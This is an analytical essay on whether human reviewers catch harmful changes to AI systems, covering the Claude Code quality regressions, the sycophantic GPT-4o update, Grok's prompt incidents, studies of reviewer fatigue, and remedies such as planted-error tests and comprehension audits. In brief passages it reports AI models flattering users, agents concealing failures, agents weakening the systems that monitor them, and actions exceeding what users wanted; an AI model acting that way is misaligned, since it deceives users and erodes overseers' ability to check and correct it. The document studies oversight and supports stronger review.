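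The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic employees using the product. Two unrelated changes had hidden it from them in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. When it later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change with enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. That suggests software can catch errors that human reviewers miss. But this was one known bug, and the test didn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

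The third change added a sentence to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the instruction shipped with the new model on April 16. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

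Lambert quotes a remark by Amanda Askell of Anthropic about how engineers write system prompts: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." The word limit passed the tests Anthropic had written down. A small loss is easy to miss in this way. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, and over many runs the old prompt would solve 80% of them and the new one 77%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

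√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 500] ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

About one time in eight, the worse prompt would score at least as well as the better one. A team that acted only on drops significant at the usual 5% level would miss this drop nearly four times in five. To catch it 80% of the time, the team would need about 2,900 tasks, or fewer if the same tasks are hard under both prompts. However, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the missed drop to a test set that was too narrow, and a larger set with the same gap would have missed it too.

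Customers raised the objections to all three changes. Stella Laurenzo, for example, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with more than 230,000 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ says the postmortem doesn't verify all of her claims, but her findings fit the three causes closely. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March but couldn't reproduce the problems at first. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early responses.

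### The engineers' choices

The five changes in these incidents give different answers to the four questions about an engineer's role.

| Change | Goal that people set | Who understood the effect before release | Who could have refused | Judgment that would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A model that users like and find useful | Some testers, at least partly | Those who decided on the launch | Trusting the testers over the A/B test |
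| Grok's old instructions | Blunt, engaging replies | Apparently nobody | Staff, had they known the text was live | Checking everything Grok received |
| Claude Code's reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Anthropic's team | Anthropic's team | Valuing quality over speed |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Cheaper, faster resumed sessions | Nobody | Code reviewers | Testing sessions left idle for an hour |
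| Claude Code's word limit | Shorter answers | Nobody | Anthropic's team | Choosing a broader evaluation |

People set the goal every time, as the optimists expect. In these cases they also wrote the instructions and approved the code, and no optimizer chose the text, so the failures aren't evidence that automated search took control away from anyone. But they are a reason not to assume that a harness is under control because people wrote it, since in three of the five cases it seems nobody knew what the change would do.

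At OpenAI, the testers understood more than the managers but had no authority to stop the launch. HH would have shipped in the same form if they had loved it, so their judgment made no difference this time. The managers' judgment did make a difference, since they discussed whether to wait and other managers could plausibly have done so, given that OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". No rule required them to ship the version with the best numbers, but they shipped it anyway.

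Whoever approved the word limit is harder to blame. A good engineer could read that sentence and worry that Claude would explain its work less, but still not know whether its code would suffer. The influential decision came earlier, when somebody chose which evaluations a prompt had to pass. The retailer's engineer made the same sort of decision when she added her refund test. With reasoning effort, by contrast, Anthropic would have learned little from a broader test, and a team with other priorities would have left the setting alone.

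Users influenced the reversals more than any engineer influenced the releases. They saw the behavior, disliked it, and said so publicly. A company can also watch for bad behavior itself, but it can't assume its monitoring will keep working. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems it used to monitor them.

### The reforms and what became of them

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems, among others, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else.

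Some evidence suggests that OpenAI changed its behavior. GPT-5, released in August 2025, agreed less readily with users and pushed back on delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The clearest sign that OpenAI will block a launch over a model's behavior is its decision in September 2026 to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. But that model had done poorly on formal alignment tests, so the worried researchers had test results to support their concerns. OpenAI has yet to show publicly that it would stop the release of a model with excellent scores because experienced testers don't like it.

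OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. In November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked colleagues to include the words in a check of GPT-5.1 for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The numbers didn't seem alarming, so they didn't investigate further.

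GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often than before. This time OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. In training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favored metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to the rest of the model. As with the thumbs-up reward, engineers had set a sensible goal but also got behavior they hadn't intended. They found the cause after GPT-5.5 had started training, so they added an instruction to the prompt of OpenAI's coding agent to suppress mentions of goblins.

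OpenAI listened to its researcher here, but the case does not test the promise, because a few goblins are not a good reason to block a launch. The company noticed the goblin habit, judged it minor, and had trained another model with it before finding the cause. The same sequence would be more worrying with a harmful habit.

The pressure that favored HH continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that in December, Altman told staff that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. LM Arena scores models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, so a flattering model has an advantage there too.

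In August 2025, OpenAI also moved the roughly 14-person team that had objected to HH into the larger group that trains models after their initial training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. The team may now be able to catch a problem before a candidate reaches the vibe check, but it reports to the head of the group whose models it would be criticizing.

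xAI promised better monitoring, new checks before release, and publication of the Grok bot's new prompt. Within a week it had two more faults to explain, this time in its new model, Grok 4. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes and used them in its answer. Asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts and published them, as Willison (2025) recorded. These faults came from the combination of a model and a search tool, and a reader of the prompt could easily have missed them. They don't show that xAI broke its promise, because Grok 4 had launched before xAI made it.

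Publishing the prompts let outsiders see what xAI still wanted from Grok. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that Grok 4's prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided they were "well substantiated". Someone at xAI evidently decided to keep that instruction after the incident.

Anthropic's promises were the most detailed. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing what each line contributes. It would gradually release changes that might make Claude less intelligent. More of its employees would use the exact public version, so they should be less likely to miss a bug because of internal experiments.

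If these rules had applied in March, they would probably have caught the word limit, since the broader evaluations did catch it in April. They might not have caught the lost reasoning, which came from code rather than the prompt and appeared only in sessions left idle. The lower reasoning effort might well have passed too, because Anthropic already knew about the drawback and had accepted it.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has kept its promise, because a prompt that fails its evaluations never reaches them. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because the wording the user quotes, "short and concise", isn't in the 25-word rule and may come from an instruction that Anthropic never said it would remove.

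The promise also becomes harder to keep as the number of changes grows. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July 2026, a Claude tool that works inside Slack was landing 65% of the team's product engineering changes. Automated evaluations can keep up with that pace more easily than people can, but someone still has to notice gaps in the evaluations, as customers did in April.

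### Objections that worked

All three bad changes reached the public, so we can't tell from these incidents how often an employee's objection stops a bad change before anyone outside hears of it.

Two companies' published failures could look identical even if human judgment stopped 72% of harmful changes at one and none at the other. Suppose engineers at the first company propose 100 harmful changes over several years. Reviewers object to 80 of them, and managers stop 72 and overrule the objections to the other 8. At the second company, engineers propose only 28 harmful changes over the same period. Reviewers object to 8, and managers overrule them every time. Both companies release 28 harmful changes, 8 of them over a reviewer's objection.

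Mistaken objections also go unrecorded. The report on HH describes one occasion when OpenAI's testers were right, but to know how seriously OpenAI should have taken them, we would need to know how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and testers have doubts about 80% of the harmful ones. If they also have doubts about 20% of the good updates, then an update they doubt has a 31% chance of being harmful, which is a strong reason to delay and look closer. If they have doubts about 70% of the good ones, the chance is only 11%, barely above the 10% for any update.

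Published failures also overrepresent harm that people notice. People readily share screenshots of flattery and praise for Hitler, and Claude Code's customers are programmers who can analyze thousands of their own sessions. The retailer's customers each see only one slow conversation about a refund, and most never learn that it was part of a pattern.

Companies have little reason to publicize the changes they stop. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* points out that most users never see the internal debate before a release. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. A rejected support prompt has no launch date, so people outside the company wouldn't notice that it was missing.

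## Studies of whether human reviewers catch errors

Companies rarely know how many errors their reviewers miss, but a researcher can plant an error and count how many people notice it. Researchers can also measure how reviewing changes when machines produce more of the work. Most of these studies concern pilots, doctors and people who use coding agents, and few concern engineers who decide whether to ship a new harness.

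### Why good automation weakens the reviewer

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of automated factories and cockpits automate the tasks they understand and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine works, the less practice that person gets, and the less they know about what it is doing when something goes wrong. The remaining failures also tend to be unusual and to require the most skill. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation might therefore need the greatest investment in training people.

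Later researchers have studied several ways reviewers fail. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Approval fatigue* sets in when reviewers have answered so many similar requests that they stop reading them. Skill loss happens more slowly, when reviewers no longer do the work themselves, and a break won't reverse it, though it may cure fatigue.

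*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents cause all of these problems at once. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plans, commands and explanations, which arrive faster than she can read them. The more she relies on the agent, the less she practices the skills she needs to check it.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors' skills changed after Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22% of the time afterward. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes during the same period may explain the drop.

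Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that measured brain activity during essay writing and found weaker connections between brain regions in people who used a language model. Writing an essay is quite unlike reviewing a machine's work, so this is weak evidence about oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a more relevant experiment, in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly chose which of them could use AI. The developers with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. This is evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

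### When approvals become the metric

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what companies do with careless approvals:

1. A tired user approves an agent's plan because the explanation sounds fluent.
2. The company records the approval as a success.
3. Training or evaluation then favors whatever won approval, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out complications.
4. The next user sees less that might make her stop and think, and approves even faster.

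They call this a potential loop, and no experiment they cite demonstrates all of it. Parts of it have some support, including studies in which people preferred flattering models and others in which agents concealed their failures. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o shows how a company can reward the wrong thing without meaning to.

The loop doesn't require anyone to change a model's weights. Suppose a company uses an optimizer to choose the agent's harness based on how often users approve the agent's requests. One harness has the agent mention that a command will delete old backups, and users approve 90% of its requests. Another leaves out the warning, and users approve 97%. The optimizer will choose the second, although the first gives users a better chance of catching a mistake.

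Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is plausible, but it relies partly on users' own reports of losing focus, and some evidence suggests that experienced users do adapt.

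Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people more likely to accept a suggestion. Better tools also can't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

The last objection is that well-aligned models won't need much oversight. The reply is that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on human preferences can't make up for poor oversight if the same tired users provide the ratings.

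### Approval rates and a planted command

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many people approve by reflex.

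The approval rate alone can't establish whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and so approves 99%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97% and will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. The better reviewer has the higher approval rate, so we also need to know which requests each reviewer refused.

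The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with than single commands do, but these users don't approve everything an agent proposes.

Experienced users also seem to approve fewer individual steps, but they may still be watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, though The Decoder considers the increase small.

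Anthropic's experiment with a planted command is stronger evidence of carelessness. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests.

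The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, since nothing they cared about was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with *auto mode*, in which a model decides whether each command may run. Still, the difference between the testers and a careful reviewer is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

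Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human reviewers would have made almost no difference to how many were stopped.

Careful review can still be useful. In an earlier test, auto mode let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a real user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

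### Code review as the volume grows

Developers can answer a permission request in seconds, but they are supposed to read a colleague's code properly before accepting it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changed at a software company whose technology chief had asked for the number of code changes per engineer to double within a year. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

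The share of changes that were reversals fell slightly, though one might expect it to rise if reviewers had been letting through many more bad changes. Developers also weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is also strong evidence against the view that machine-written code soon overwhelms a company.

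Counting reversals misses many errors, though. A company reverses a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides that removing the change is better than repairing it. The retailer, for example, would never reverse its refund prompt, because its only metric improved. The count also leaves out code that works today but is hard to maintain, and faults that cause trouble a year later. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer grew faster than changes overall, but they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The number of reversals can also grow even when their share of all changes does not. They estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8.

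Meanwhile, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

The human reviews that disappeared may never have prevented many reversals, or the automated reviewers may have done the job equally well. Quality may also have fallen in ways that reversals don't measure. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

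Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would fall to 35%. The simplest explanation is that reviewers have a roughly fixed amount of attention and are spreading it over more code, whether or not AI helped write it.

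In the full dataset, people reviewed fewer than 30% of changes from accounts that submit them in bulk, compared with about 80% of ordinary changes without detected AI use. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

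When people do review AI-written code, they may be more careful with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most trusted AI-written changes less at first. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author. These findings are evidence against the idea that reviewers are simply too impressed by AI, and their main problem seems to be the volume of code they have to review.

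### How far this applies to engineers

The engineer at the retailer has advantages over someone who answers permission requests in the middle of other work. Deciding on the release is her job, and she can spend an afternoon on a new prompt, read conversations, run more tests and ask the refunds department a question. If users push back on plans far more often than on commands, an engineer who makes one large decision a week may well be more careful than Anthropic's testers were.

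Engineers can also do much of their oversight before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in summer 2025. The developers limited what their agents could delete, wrote standing instructions, planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. One developer reported reading and approving every line, because colleagues rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works.

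Other developers understood less of what they approved. One had only a "very surface level" understanding of code that an agent had written. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. When an agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Another developer used an agent that a different team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model.

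This was a small study, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, which relies on these interviews, so the two papers aren't independent. But the interviews show that expertise doesn't prevent people from taking shortcuts. The reviewers studied by He and colleagues were also professional engineers, and they commented on a smaller share of changes as the volume grew.

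Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models carry out.

The number of changes per reviewer probably matters more than the reviewer's job title. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to read a new prompt and enough conversations to understand its effects. She can do that for one release a week. If optimizers improve ten assistants every day, reviewing them all would take her 20 hours a day, so most of the prompts will ship based on their scores, without her review. And if she no longer writes prompts herself, she may slowly lose the experience that would have made her suspicious of the refund line.

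This last step is an inference, because none of these studies measured how many engineers notice a harmful line planted in an optimized prompt. The research on operators is good reason to run that test, but it can't establish the result.

### What laws ask of overseers

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

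Green wanted institutions to take more responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the proposal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and intervene in, override or disregard what the system does. Bodkin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system. The Act also can't ensure that someone who knows about automation bias will resist it.

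The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026, and those built into products that other EU safety laws cover by August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

Under Article 14, the engineer's role is mainly to build the means of oversight. If she works on a system that screens job applicants, she may have to give recruiters a way to override it. The article doesn't require anyone to understand each new prompt before it ships. Other parts of the Act cover substantial modifications to high-risk systems, but many prompt changes probably won't count as substantial. The retailer's support assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

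Green was also writing about officials who use an algorithm's recommendations, not the people who configure it, but his proposal would suit the retailer well. Before relying on an engineer's approval as a safeguard, the company would have to show that engineers in her position catch bad prompts.

### Remedies for weak review

Asking people to make fewer decisions can reduce fatigue. Auto mode does this by handling routine commands itself, and it returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But this worsens the problem Bainbridge described, because people who rarely intervene get less practice.

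Reviewers may catch more errors if they do some of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having them regularly do tasks without AI, and cite a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants in a flight simulator had to notice failures in an automatic engine monitor while doing other tasks, and at first they missed most of the failures. Some then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over. An engineer might do the equivalent by diagnosing a few failed conversations by hand each month, though none of these researchers tested that.

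Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. The second group accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A company that judges its review software by user satisfaction might therefore remove a feature that reduces errors.

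At the retailer, the engineer could write down how she expects a new prompt to affect customers before seeing its 78% score. She should probably also wait to read the optimizer's explanation. When Anthropic built auto mode, it found that the reviewing model was worse at catching overreach when it could read Claude's messages and the results of Claude's actions, so Anthropic removed both from the model's input. People may react differently, but a persuasive explanation can also lead a human reviewer to a bad decision.

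Planting known errors tests whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A retailer could occasionally add a prompt that discourages valid refund claims to the optimizer's candidates. If engineers approve it, their approval of other prompts is weak evidence that those prompts are sound. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that managers could turn such tests into workplace surveillance, and that reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

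Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can. Auditors can check a random sample of projects. If 25% of all projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. No company has yet tried these audits, and they could miss the retailer's problem if the auditors asked how the prompt works but not what happens to a customer who gives up.

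Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make engineers more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the automation more often. But an engineer whose name is on a form may not feel accountable for the result if she expects her company to overrule her.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend separating the person who reviews a change from anyone who benefits when it passes, and dropping targets that reward speed over scrutiny. They don't measure how well this works. OpenAI did something close to the opposite when it moved the team that had objected to its flattering model into the group that trains the models. At the retailer, an engineer whose bonus depends on the resolution rate shouldn't approve the prompt that raises it.
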